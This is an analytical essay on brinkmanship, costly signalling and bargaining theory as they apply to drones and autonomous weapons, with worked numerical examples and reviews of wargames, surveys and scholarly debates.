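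In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2003) defines a state's resolve as the highest risk of disaster it would accept rather than submit. If winning is worth 10, submitting 0 and disaster −990, that limit is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. If the state would lose an ally by submitting, so that submitting is worth −10, the limit doubles to 2 per cent. This definition helps to explain why two nuclear arsenals do not simply cancel each other out. Even if disaster would be equally bad for both states, one may care more about the issue and so accept a higher risk.

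The formula assumes that standing firm will succeed, but the opponent may hold out too. Suppose one more day carries a 0.1 per cent risk of disaster, which gives the state an expected loss of about 1. If the prize is worth 10, the extra day is worthwhile only if the opponent has at least a 10 per cent chance of giving way during it. A leader who sees that 0.1 per cent is far below the limit, but doesn't consider what the extra day is likely to gain, can stay in a crisis much too long.

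### Powell's auction

In Powell's model, each state knows its own resolve but can only estimate the other's. The risk of disaster grows as the crisis goes on, and each state decides how much risk to accept before quitting. If state A will accept a 3 per cent risk and state B only 2 per cent, B quits at 2 per cent and A wins, unless disaster has already happened. Both states have then run a 2 per cent risk. Powell compares this to an auction in which the highest bidder takes the prize but every bidder pays the second-highest bid.

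If both states know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis, because the less resolute state would be risking war with no chance of winning. A crisis can occur only when each state thinks it may be the more resolute one. As the crisis continues, each learns that the other is more resolute than it had believed. Even so, states usually stop well short of their limits, meaning the highest risk of war they would accept. In one of Powell's illustrative cases, each side sees an even chance that the other's limit is 10 per cent or less, and a state whose own limit is 10 per cent runs a risk of about 1.5 per cent. Holding out longer would improve its chance of winning, but by too little to justify the extra danger.

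Powell also shows that leaders need not be reckless to use brinkmanship, contrary to a common belief. A government can hate every increase in risk but still accept it because it hates backing down more. The Cuban missile crisis fits this description. According to Dixit and colleagues, the Soviet leadership decided on 22 October, before Kennedy had announced the blockade, not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, but it kept looking for a better deal. The Americans knew none of this. Khrushchev then demanded more, apparently encouraged by how gently the US Navy was enforcing the blockade.

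Meanwhile the risk kept rising in ways neither leader had chosen. Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. The American fighters sent up after the second incident carried nuclear-tipped missiles because standard alert procedures required it, as Pauly and McDermott recount in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). Washington was planning an air strike for the following Monday or Tuesday when Khrushchev gave way.

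Some scholars doubt that shared risk is what makes an opponent yield. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent if it has a conventional military option that can succeed without crossing the thresholds it wants to respect. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) adds a trade-off to the brinkmanship model, in which using more force brings more power but also more risk. In this model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side.

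The disagreement affects what a state should want from autonomous weapons. If limited military success is what coerces an opponent, a commander needs weapons that operate exactly as ordered, and every accident is a setback. But if shared risk is what coerces an opponent, some of the leverage comes from the chance that the weapons will not operate as ordered.

### Autonomous forces as a source of risk

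A policy roundtable published by RJISSF points out that Schelling's strategy assumes inadvertent war is a strong possibility. Autonomous forces may make that assumption more realistic. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists several ways AI could add to the danger, including machine miscalculation, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the bypassing of firebreaks that depend on people.

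Raising the risk of war creates leverage only if the opponent can perceive the risk, has time to back down as it rises, and expects backing down to end it.

When a destroyer cuts across a rival's bow, both navies can see the risk, but neither can observe the error rate of the software on an uncrewed ship, and even the owner may not know it. James Johnson, who wrote *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, suggested in a summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point that this uncertainty could make an adversary more cautious. Johnson added that a state would find it hard to demonstrate a posture based on it before a crisis.

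A state may also underestimate the risk instead of becoming cautious. Suppose each encounter between the ships carries a 0.1 per cent risk of disaster, but a state that will accept a total risk of 1 per cent thinks the figure is 0.01 per cent. It will expect to reach its limit after about a hundred encounters, when the accumulated risk is actually 9.5 per cent. A run of uneventful encounters could easily produce this mistake. The political scientists Peter Katzenstein and Lucia Seybert, whom Pauly and McDermott cite, object that Schelling confused risk, which has calculable odds, with uncertainty, which does not. Their objection applies more strongly to new software than it did to ships and aircraft that crews had operated for years.

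An interaction here means a move by one side and the other's response to it. If each interaction carries an independent risk r of disaster, the accumulated risk after n interactions is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The table uses a risk of 0.1 per cent per interaction.

| Interactions | Accumulated risk | Time at one a day | Time at one a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10 days | 10 seconds |
| 100 | 9.5% | about 3 months | under 2 minutes |
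| 1,000 | 63% | nearly 3 years | under 17 minutes |

If each interaction adds about 0.1 percentage points to the risk of war, a government willing to accept a 1 per cent risk reaches its limit after ten interactions. It has ten days to reconsider if there is one interaction a day, but only ten seconds if there is one a second, which is too little time to call the president.

In theory, the speed of a crisis should not matter as long as states can drop out whenever they like. Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, found that the total risk states run does not depend on how fast the danger builds. They drop out sooner when a crisis heats up more quickly, because they care about the risk and not the time. But if leaders confer every fifteen minutes and their machines interact every second, 900 interactions pass before the leaders can drop out, with an accumulated risk of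 59 per cent. Such leaders can respect a 1 per cent limit only before they release the machines.

These figures probably overstate the danger, because copies of the same program tend to share the same flaws, and so their failures are not independent. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the program contains a flaw that always causes disaster, and otherwise it is safe, so a thousand interactions carry the same total risk as one.

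The other reason is that a clash between drones is not a nuclear war. Pauly and McDermott compare accidents to ledges on the way down a cliff, where a climber who has fallen can still decide what to do next. After most accidents a leader would still have to order the next step, so the chance that any single interaction ends in disaster may be far below 0.1 per cent. If it is one in a million, two machines that interact once a second would take almost three hours to reach the 1 per cent limit. But a thousand such pairs would reach it in about ten seconds, so using many machines can cancel much of the benefit of making each one safer.

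Fast machines might also shorten a war, leaving less time for accidents. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models accidental nuclear escalation as a risk per unit of time, which is higher when states have automated more of their launch decisions. The total risk therefore depends on how long the fighting lasts. With a nuclear risk of 0.1 per cent a day and a 10 per cent daily chance that the war ends in some other way, the total nuclear risk is about 1 per cent. If automation made both rates ten times higher, the total would stay the same.

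Schram uses this logic to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian Revolution of 1956 so forcefully, since a short operation left less time for things to go wrong. On this view, speed is most dangerous when machines make the fighting faster without ending the war any sooner. That seems most likely between evenly matched forces, which in Schram's account fight the longest. Schram leaves open whether rapid decision-making itself raises the risk of escalation.

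Like any other threat, brinkmanship needs an assurance that conceding will end the danger. The climber's partner concedes in order to stop the dancing. Suppose a state that submits still faces a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster because the opponent's machines remain active. With the values used above, submitting is now worth about −5 instead of 0. This makes the state more willing to hold out, raising its limit from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

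Johnson worries that machines built to pursue tactical advantage might classify an attempt to calm a crisis as preparation for an attack. In experimental wargames at RAND that Johnson describes, the risk of escalation was generally lower when people rather than machines made most of the decisions, partly because people had time to devise ways out and understood signals better. The findings are tentative. Johnson also notes that a miscalculation seemed less serious when machines made most of the decisions, because fewer lives were at stake. That could tempt a government to let a crisis run further than it would with crewed ships.

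### The Universal Schelling Machine

Pauly and McDermott think Schelling left out the most important source of chance, the person in charge. Unless a state has built a doomsday machine, an accident leads to nuclear war only if somebody decides to start one. A purely rational leader would refuse, so accidents alone should not frighten opponents much. Opponents fear instead that the leader will be too angry, humiliated or afraid to refuse. If this is right, a machine without emotions would remove some of the chance that brinkmanship depends on, as well as the fear that makes people back down.

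In *AI Arms and Influence* (2019), Kenneth Payne considered what would happen if a machine took over a confrontation. His imaginary "Universal Schelling Machine" can escalate on its own. Its owner wants it to win disputes, by compelling the opponent if necessary, and might build it because events move too fast for people.

Modern AI systems are opaque, so at first the threat rests on a shared risk: neither the owner nor the opponent can be sure how far the machine will go. Payne expects this uncertainty to make both sides careful, which is good for stability. Once the owner switches the machine on without keeping any means of intervening, the threat is closer to an irrevocable commitment, because the owner can no longer decide whether to escalate. The opponent may still back down, provided that it has not switched on a machine of its own.

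If both sides rely on machines, Payne argues, nobody can say at what point either machine would accept defeat, because neither is "intimidated, or fearful in the same way we are". He does not claim that the machines must escalate until everything is destroyed.

Fear may matter less here than Payne suggests. The formula for the greatest risk worth running does not include fear, and a machine that valued disaster at −990 and estimated the risk correctly would stop at 1 per cent. The danger is that its designers may give it the wrong values. If they trained it to win naval engagements and counted only the ships it might lose, the worst outcome might be worth −10 instead of −990, and its limit would rise to 10/20, or 50 per cent. The machine would then act as if it were fearless, although it was weighing losses exactly as its designers had specified.

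Designers can therefore answer Payne by building in a stopping rule. Payne anticipates this, imagining an owner who adds an instruction not to devastate the planet, and then asks, "how much escalation is too much?" The formula answers that question in principle, but to apply it the machine would have to estimate the chance that its next move leads to nuclear war, which depends on both sides' leaders and software. It would also have to add up the risk that it and every other machine on its side had already run.

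A stopping rule is also a problem if the opponent knows exactly what it is. Payne illustrates this with a self-driving concept car from Jaguar Land Rover that always stops for pedestrians. People who knew this could step into the road whenever they liked and hold up traffic. The designers gave the car cartoon eyes that look at pedestrians, which Payne interprets as making people less sure that it will stop. Opponents could similarly exploit a military machine known to give way at a 1 per cent risk. In Powell's model, any opponent known to tolerate more risk would win without a contest.

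Keeping the rule completely secret is no better. An opponent that thinks the machine will never stop may see no point in conceding, and may try to destroy it first. A state can avoid both problems by separating two rules that are easy to confuse. The first makes the machine stop when the opponent yields. The opponent should know this rule in detail, including what counts as yielding, such as turning its ships around. The second makes the machine back down when the risk becomes too high. The opponent should believe that this rule exists but not know where the limit lies. States know roughly this much about each other's leaders in an ordinary crisis.

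Both rules have to be believable, but software is hard to show to an enemy. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that making truthful claims about automated threats could make later claims more believable. A state might similarly build trust by letting rivals watch its machines break off when required in exercises or minor encounters, though it could still change the software before a serious crisis.

Governments might accept a pause more readily than a rule for giving way. After a set number of interactions, the machines would hold their positions and return the decision to their governments. The pause would not reveal how much risk either government was willing to run, and it would restore the chance to quit that Nalebuff's result depends on. It would work only if both sides' machines paused, or if the one still running did not treat the other's pause as an opportunity to attack.

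## Signalling resolve with forces that put no soldiers at risk

A state that would fight for an island and a state that is bluffing can send the same ultimatum. Both gain if the target gives way, so the target learns little from the ultimatum alone. To be believed, the resolved state has to send a costly signal, meaning an action whose risks or losses a bluffer would not accept. Governments have often done this by calling up soldiers, moving them to a border or stationing them where they might die. A state that uses machines for these jobs instead sacrifices less to send the signal.

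In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to signal resolve. They can sink costs by spending money up front on something like a mobilisation, or tie their hands with a commitment that hurts them only if they back down, such as a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking.

Suppose a challenger values the island at 30, has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war over it, and would lose 40 in the fighting. War is then worth 0.8 × 30 − 40, or −16, so any threat the challenger makes is a bluff. If mobilising costs 35, the challenger will not mobilise, because it would end up 5 worse off even if the target gave way immediately. A target that sees a mobilisation can therefore rule out this kind of bluffer. If the leader instead makes a public promise and would lose 20 by breaking it, backing down becomes worse than fighting, so the challenger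 is no longer bluffing.

The promise costs nothing if the target yields, whereas the money spent on mobilising is gone either way. Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer to tie their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that leaders mostly avoid tying their hands and would rather sink costs, because they can then still stay out of a war they would regret.

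### Tripwires

A tripwire force is a small garrison stationed where an invader would probably have to kill some of its members. It is too weak to stop the invasion, but the deaths would make it hard for its government to stay out of the war. Zegart's *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (2014) gives the example of American troops in Germany during the Cold War, who "were deployed to die". A tripwire combines both of Fearon's costs. The government pays for the garrison and risks its soldiers' lives from the first day, and an attack on them would make doing nothing more politically damaging.

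Suppose that going to war for an ally is worth −25 to the defender, and that staying out is worth 0. The invader can expect the defender to stay out. But if the defender had stationed a garrison with the ally, and abandoning the ally after those soldiers had died was worth −35, the defender would fight, and an invader who understood this might not attack. If machines replaced the soldiers, and losing them without responding was worth only −2, the defender would again be better off staying out, and the garrison would no longer work as a tripwire.

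Machines might still help by reducing the defender's losses in the war itself. If they took over enough of the fighting to raise the value of intervening from −25 to −1, the defender would rather fight than accept the loss of its machines. Whether they can do this depends on how much damage the invader can inflict on the defender's own territory.

Scholars also disagree about how well tripwire forces deter when they are made up of soldiers. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that they work through nationalism, so that even a small force makes it hard for the defender to back down.

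*The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) concludes that this hope is misplaced and recommends sending troops only in numbers that can shift the local balance of power. Reiter goes further, arguing that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy never sent small contingents to Europe to tie their own hands. If the sceptics are right, a government that replaces a token garrison with machines loses little deterrence. A machine force large enough to slow an invasion might even deter better than the soldiers did, though by denial rather than by signalling resolve.

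### Weak targets and equals

Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, ask what cheap forces do to the credibility of threats. They start from the fact that these weapons lower the human, financial and political cost of using force. The United States lost no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015, for example. In their model, a challenger is resolved when

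pv − c > 0,

where p is now its chance of winning the war, v is the value it places on the stake and c is its cost of war. Rearranging gives v > c/p, so c/p is the smallest stake worth fighting for.

Signals matter because the target cannot see v. The bluffer who most wants the stake values it at just under c/p and would give up almost that much to get it without a war. If the target will yield to anyone who bears a sunk cost, that cost has to reach c/p to screen out every bluffer. The sunk cost required therefore falls as c falls.

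The effect depends on where the losses in a war come from. In the table below, which uses illustrative numbers, the challenger loses 40 if it fights with crewed forces and 4 if it fights with uncrewed ones. A weak target cannot inflict any other losses. A target as strong as the challenger can also inflict a loss of 400 by damaging its cities, whichever forces the challenger sends.

| | Weak target | Equal |
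|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning (p) | 80% | 50% |
| Cost of war with crews (c) | 40 | 440 |
| Cost of war with machines (c) | 4 | 404 |
| Smallest stake worth a war, with crews (c/p) | 50 | 880 |
| Smallest stake worth a war, with machines (c/p) | 5 | 808 |

Against the weak target, machines cut the threshold by 90 per cent. Suppose the target thinks the challenger's v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. It would see a 50 per cent chance that a threat is genuine if the challenger had to send crews, and a 95 per cent chance if it could send machines. In the second case, the target may give way without waiting for any signal. Against an equal, machines cut the threshold by only 8 per cent. A challenger that spends 5 on moving drones to the border has therefore done enough to convince a weak target, but has given an equal almost no evidence that its threat is genuine.

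Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect rivals of similar strength to keep using costly signals, including tripwires. They also think that risking soldiers' lives will become a stronger signal as fewer wars require it. A government that protects its forward troops by replacing them with machines also gives up one of the few signals that might convince a strong opponent of its resolve.

Easily gained credibility has drawbacks for the strong state as well. Stakes valued between 5 and 50 did not justify a war before, and now they do, so Sterbenz and Trager expect more threats over minor issues. Private diplomacy may not help settle them. A private demand is often convincing because making it risks something, such as driving the other side to find allies, but a very powerful state has little to fear from that. Sterbenz and Trager expect such states to rely more on their reputations. This gives the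 challenger a reason to carry out threats it would rather drop, and the target a reason to resist demands it would otherwise accept.

### Cheap threats and staying power

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cheap Threats* (2016). She argues that drones, contractors and precise air power let the United States use force with so little sacrifice that threatening to use it shows no real determination. She counts 19 American attempts at compellence and finds that 55 per cent succeeded during the Cold War, but only 25 per cent afterwards.

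*Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser's review of the book, shows that the evidence is weak. The percentages represent six successes in eleven cases and two in eight. Sechser doubts three of the six. There is no evidence that a rumoured nuclear threat to China in 1953 reached Beijing. The naval deployment during Jordan's 1970 crisis was meant to keep the Soviet Union out, not to make Syria withdraw. The bombing of North Vietnam in 1972 produced an agreement virtually identical to one Hanoi had already accepted. Without these three, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 per cent.

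Sechser also asks why an adversary would doubt a threat that takes little sacrifice to carry out. Chamberlain answers that adversaries expected the United States to bomb for a while and then leave. Sechser replies that the adversaries were right, because the ground wars the United States needed to impose its will still required large sacrifices. In 2011 President Obama publicly ruled out ground troops in Libya, so Qaddafi could see the limit of what the Americans would do.

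Both sides of this dispute are consistent with the formula. Machines lower c, but they may also lower p if the state will send nothing else. If drones alone had a 5 per cent chance of winning, the smallest stake worth a war would be 4/0.05, or 80, compared with 50 for crewed forces that usually win. Even a target that fully believes the drones will come may prefer to endure them.

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks a state with drones can credibly threaten to keep fighting for a long time. An expensive deployment shows that a government is willing to start a war, but not that its public will support the war for years. A drone campaign is easier to sustain because it puts no pilots at risk and the aircraft cost less. In 2014 a Reaper cost about $12 million, roughly a tenth of the price of an F-22 fighter.

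Zegart tested the idea by surveying 259 foreign military officers attending the U.S. National Defense University and Naval War College between 2015 and 2017. *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, a Stanford News article, reports that the results suggested high-cost threats are less credible than theorists had assumed, and that drones may be a more effective way to show resolve. The officers know more about military decisions than most survey respondents, but they were giving opinions rather than responding to an actual threat.

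Zegart's argument also covers only advanced armed drones, closer to uncrewed fighter jets than to the Reaper, held by a state whose opponent has none. She expected opponents to develop countermeasures. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) reports that about 100 countries had access to military drones by November 2025. Fewer targets therefore fit her description now. Her finding supports the weak-target column of the table but provides little evidence about the other column.

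### When someone shoots down the machine

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams, each playing the staff of an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance plane over the territory of a US ally. Four teams read that the plane was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12 and that all four crew members had died. Each team had thirty minutes to write a response plan.

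All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, chance would produce that exact split once in 35 times. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, a show of force or fighter escorts for later flights. Their members joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks. The teams that had lost a crew talked about resolve and recovering the bodies, and two of them planned to send forces into Katunia to recover them.

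The Predator was also cheaper, at about $4 million compared with $17 million for the MC-12, but the teams that lost the MC-12 talked about its crew and not its price. A survey of 158 American officers helped to separate the effect of the type of aircraft from the effect of deaths. On average, the officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had been rescued. The wargames were also limited in other ways, because all the players had American military backgrounds, no political leaders took part, and nobody played Katunia, so the teams never had to deal with its next move.

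Real incidents mostly fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Both incidents involved the same two countries and the same border, so comparing them is unusually informative, although the second may have provoked more anger because it followed the first.

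On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) attributes this restraint to the aircraft being a drone, and President Trump said much the same: "We had nobody in the drone." But Trump had approved air strikes before calling them off, so the absence of a crew did not guarantee restraint.

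Deaths do not make retaliation automatic either. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack. This counts against tripwire theory, which relies on deaths to bring a country into a war.

### Calmer incidents, and more of them

Restraint after a loss can encourage the other side to cause more losses. Lin-Greenberg reports seeing this in another of his wargames, where players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* found a similar pattern in a 2016 survey of 259 members of the American public. Half the respondents read about a territorial dispute involving drones, and half read about one involving crewed aircraft.

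| Share who approved | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Sending their own aircraft, with a 50% chance of losing it | 52% | about 42% |
| Shooting down the other side's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| Shooting down the next enemy plane after losing their own | 23% | 64% |

If the approval rates were the actual odds of each action, a drone flight would lead to a shoot-down and then to retaliation 17 per cent of the time (0.72 × 0.23), compared with 29 per cent for a crewed flight. Each drone flight would be safer, but a state that sent drones more than about 1.7 times as often as it would have sent crewed aircraft would cause more escalation overall. Approval in a survey is not a forecast of what governments do, so the exact ratio matters less than the general point that enough extra flights can outweigh the lower risk of each one.

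The ratio probably varies between countries too. In CNAS's Indian sample, the difference between losing a drone and losing a crewed plane was not statistically significant, and respondents were much more willing than Americans to escalate over a drone. CNAS suggests this is because the Indian respondents were more used to cross-border clashes. A state that learned from American behaviour that drones are safe to shoot at could badly misjudge how India would respond.

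Russia's flights into NATO territory in 2025 show how often a state may be willing to send drones. Dizikes reports that Russian drones crossed the border frequently and that NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down. When three crewed Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace in September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat. Neither kind of incursion led to a wider war. The difference in response matches CNAS's finding that people are more willing to fire at an uncrewed aircraft, though the comparison is inexact because an intercepted pilot can turn back and a drone may not.

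Lin-Greenberg, whose 2025 book *The Remote Revolution* covers such cases, describes the temptation to use drones more often as a moral hazard. But he also finds that drone confrontations have tended not to escalate. This helps in disputes that neither side wants to turn into a war, because a government that loses a drone can protest and then let the matter drop.

The same restraint weakens a tripwire. Machines on a border deter an invader only if the invader expects their destruction to start a war, and Lin-Greenberg's drone teams did not want one. A government could keep some soldiers among the machines, or promise in advance to treat an attack on the machines as an attack on its troops. One of the drone teams did something similar when it threatened force if Katunia fired again. Promising this in advance would limit the government's choices, so Reiter would expect most leaders to leave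 themselves a way out.

Autonomy could make it easier for governments to avoid escalation. Most of the evidence so far concerns remotely piloted aircraft, whose actions are clearly the owner's responsibility. If an autonomous aircraft crosses a border, its owner can blame the software, which would give both governments an excuse to let the matter drop. But a government that wanted to test its neighbour's defences could use the same excuse to keep doing so.

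Restraint may not last, either. Lin-Greenberg expects states to respond more forcefully as their losses mount, and sooner if they have few drones to lose. A rival shooting down the drones cannot easily tell when a stronger response is near. If it has shot down nine without consequences, it has some reason to expect none after the tenth, even if the other side has decided to respond to that one.

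## How cheap machines and hidden software affect the chance of a peaceful settlement

When two states fight over an island, they end up with some division of it and lose soldiers, money and equipment. Both would have been better off agreeing to that division beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this the central puzzle about war. The puzzle remains even if the winner expected to gain more than it lost, because the same result without the fighting would have been better still. An explanation of war between calculating governments therefore has to show what kept them from finding a deal or from trusting each other to keep it.

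Let the whole island be worth 1 to each state. State A would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. War would cost A an amount a and B an amount b, measured as fractions of the island's value. On average, fighting is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. If an agreement gives A a share x and B the rest, A prefers it to war when

x > p − a,

and B prefers it when 1 − x > 1 − p − b, which rearranges to

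x < p + b.

Any share for A between p − a and p + b therefore suits both sides better than war. These shares form the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, the combined cost of the war. If p is 0.6 and war would cost each side 0.1, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. If war would cost each side only 0.02, the range narrows to between 0.58 and 0.62.

The result assumes that neither government likes gambling for its own sake and that the two can divide whatever they are disputing. Fearon thought that truly indivisible issues were rare, since states can add money to a deal or link it to another issue. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

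### When war becomes cheaper

Machines that replace soldiers can lower a and b, which narrows the range. That alone does not cause a war. If both governments know p, a and b, they can settle on a share of 0.6 whether a and b are low or high. The narrower range matters when they disagree about who would win.

Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.7, while B puts A's chance at 0.6. A will insist on at least 0.7 − a, and B will concede at most 0.6 + b.

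| | War costs each side 0.1 | War costs each side 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Both put A's chance at 0.6 | A gets 0.50 to 0.70 | A gets 0.58 to 0.62 |
| A says 0.7, B says 0.6 | A gets 0.60 to 0.70 | No deal |

A deal exists only if the gap between the two estimates is smaller than a + b. At the higher costs, a deal is still possible when the governments disagree by almost 20 percentage points, but at the lower costs they must disagree by less than 4.

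Uncertainty about the other side's costs works differently. Suppose both sides accept that p is 0.6, but A thinks B's cost of war, b, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.2. A can make a modest demand that B is sure to accept or a larger one that B may fight over. Fearon showed that a state in this position will usually run some risk of war, provided its own costs are not too high. If war would cost A 0.1, its best demand is 0.65, which B will refuse 25 per cent of the time. If machines cut A's cost to 0.02 and leave B's costs unchanged, A's best demand rises to 0.69 and the chance of war to 45 per cent. But if machines also cut the range of B's possible costs to between 0 and 0.04, A's best demand is 0.61 and the chance of war is again 25 per cent. In this example, cheap machines make war more likely only if A alone has them.

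The Russian military expects drones and robots to be cheap and to reduce its losses, and it wants them to replace soldiers rather than just support them, according to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*. As in the earlier comparison of weak and equal targets, saving money and soldiers' lives matters much less against an opponent that can destroy cities. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) raises the possibility that the logic of war will still require human sacrifice after machines take over the front line. In that case, a and b would fall less than one would expect from the price of the hardware.

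RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, uses game theory to model major powers confronting each other over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving a state's chances of success, reducing the economic costs of war or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is guaranteed, but each would give America's rivals slightly more reason to use force against a third country.

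In the simple bargaining model above, lower costs narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, while better prospects of winning shift it. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and both sides know this, A can demand more, but B also has reason to concede more. The danger is that B does not notice the change, or that the third country refuses to let the major powers bargain over it. Political benefits, such as popularity after a quick victory, offset a leader's share of the costs. If these benefits exceeded both sides' combined costs, no deal would satisfy both sides. Fearon set such cases aside by treating each state as a single actor for whom war is always costly.

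The dissertation recommends that the United States develop technology that improves its chance of winning and makes mobilisation cheaper, because this would make its commitment to the third country more credible. It gives less weight to reducing the economic cost of fighting. But cheaper mobilisation is also a weaker signal of resolve. In the dissertation's study of Russian public opinion, robotic technology had no significant effect on support for a military intervention in the scenario tested, while moral arguments had the most influence. This counts against the fear that the public will back a war as soon as machines can fight it, at least in Russia and in that scenario. The model shows that the three mechanisms are logically possible, but not how often any of them would be strong enough to start a war.

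### What software hides

According to Fearon, fully rational governments can disagree about p only if at least one has private information, meaning relevant facts the other lacks. Each should then distrust its own estimate, and both could gain by comparing what they know. But each also wants a better deal, which gives a weak state reason to exaggerate its strength. As a result, nobody believes a strong state that merely describes its own strength. If it offers proof, it may lose its advantage by revealing it.

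Japan faced this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were nearly certain they would win and made no real compromises over Korea or Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

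Software makes a military's strength harder to estimate. Satellites can photograph ships and missile silos, but they can't show what a program can do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian uses of AI are often functionally identical. Miles Brundage adds that outside signs are unlikely to reveal what a country is using its computing power for. A military can also copy an improved program onto thousands of machines within hours, so even a careful estimate of its strength may soon be out of date.

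Demonstrating military software can destroy its value, because a state that shows it can blind a rival's radar gives the rival a reason to fix the radar. Some states will also hide their strength on purpose. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the US military use AI in ways that exploit deception as well as mass. That may help win a war, but rivals who expect deception will find it harder to agree beforehand on who would win.

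AI could also bring the estimates closer together. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. She thinks the dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states are guessing at each other's progress.

Fearon noted that war is so complicated that analysts with identical information can reach different conclusions, and better prediction software might narrow those differences. But the software would lack any information the other side had hidden, and each government would give its own program secrets that the other program lacked. Fearon's 2025 essay adds that there is no real test data for a future war, so a government would struggle to tell whether a new forecasting system was better than the old one or badly misleading. In the example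 above, an unfounded forecast of 0.7 rules out a deal when costs are low, whether it comes from a computer or an overconfident general.

A narrower bargaining range can change the odds of war, but even an accurate measure of both sides' costs and beliefs would not let us predict whether a particular crisis ends in war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions in Fearon's theory are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one crisis ends in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

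Hidden software may sometimes make governments more cautious. Fearon points out that a military that fears intruders in its networks cannot be confident that any complex operation will work. Suppose such doubts lead A to lower its estimate of its chance of winning to 0.5, while B still puts it at 0.6. Even if each side's losses from war would be only 0.02, the range of settlements both prefer to war now runs from 0.48 to 0.62, more than three times its former width. The effect depends on both sides having similar doubts. A state that could remove every intruder from its own networks and disable its rival's would have more reason to attack, at least for a while.

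### Testing the effect of not knowing

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis simulations that researchers ran in early 2023 to study how people respond when a rival's AI is hard to assess. Twenty-nine people with at least ten years of national security experience played the leaders of Green State, whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing except for the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it in making decisions.

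The crisis had three rounds. In the first, players chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. Players then chose a military response and decided which part of Purple's command network to attack. In the third, Purple struck both countries with conventional weapons, hit Green's early-warning radars and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

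In the third round, the players who lacked information about Purple's AI chose significantly harder conventional strikes than the other group. They argued for "escalating to de-escalate". In the first round, 60 per cent of their choices had been mid-level moves that could test the rival, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in the mix of tools they used, the overall force of their first response, the targets they chose or the nuclear risk they expected.

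CSIS says the main result was that varying levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy, but the groups differed in what they knew about Purple's AI, not in how much AI Purple had. Each group also had only about fourteen people, so a statistical test would usually miss a difference as large as 40 per cent of one group favouring an option and 60 per cent of another.

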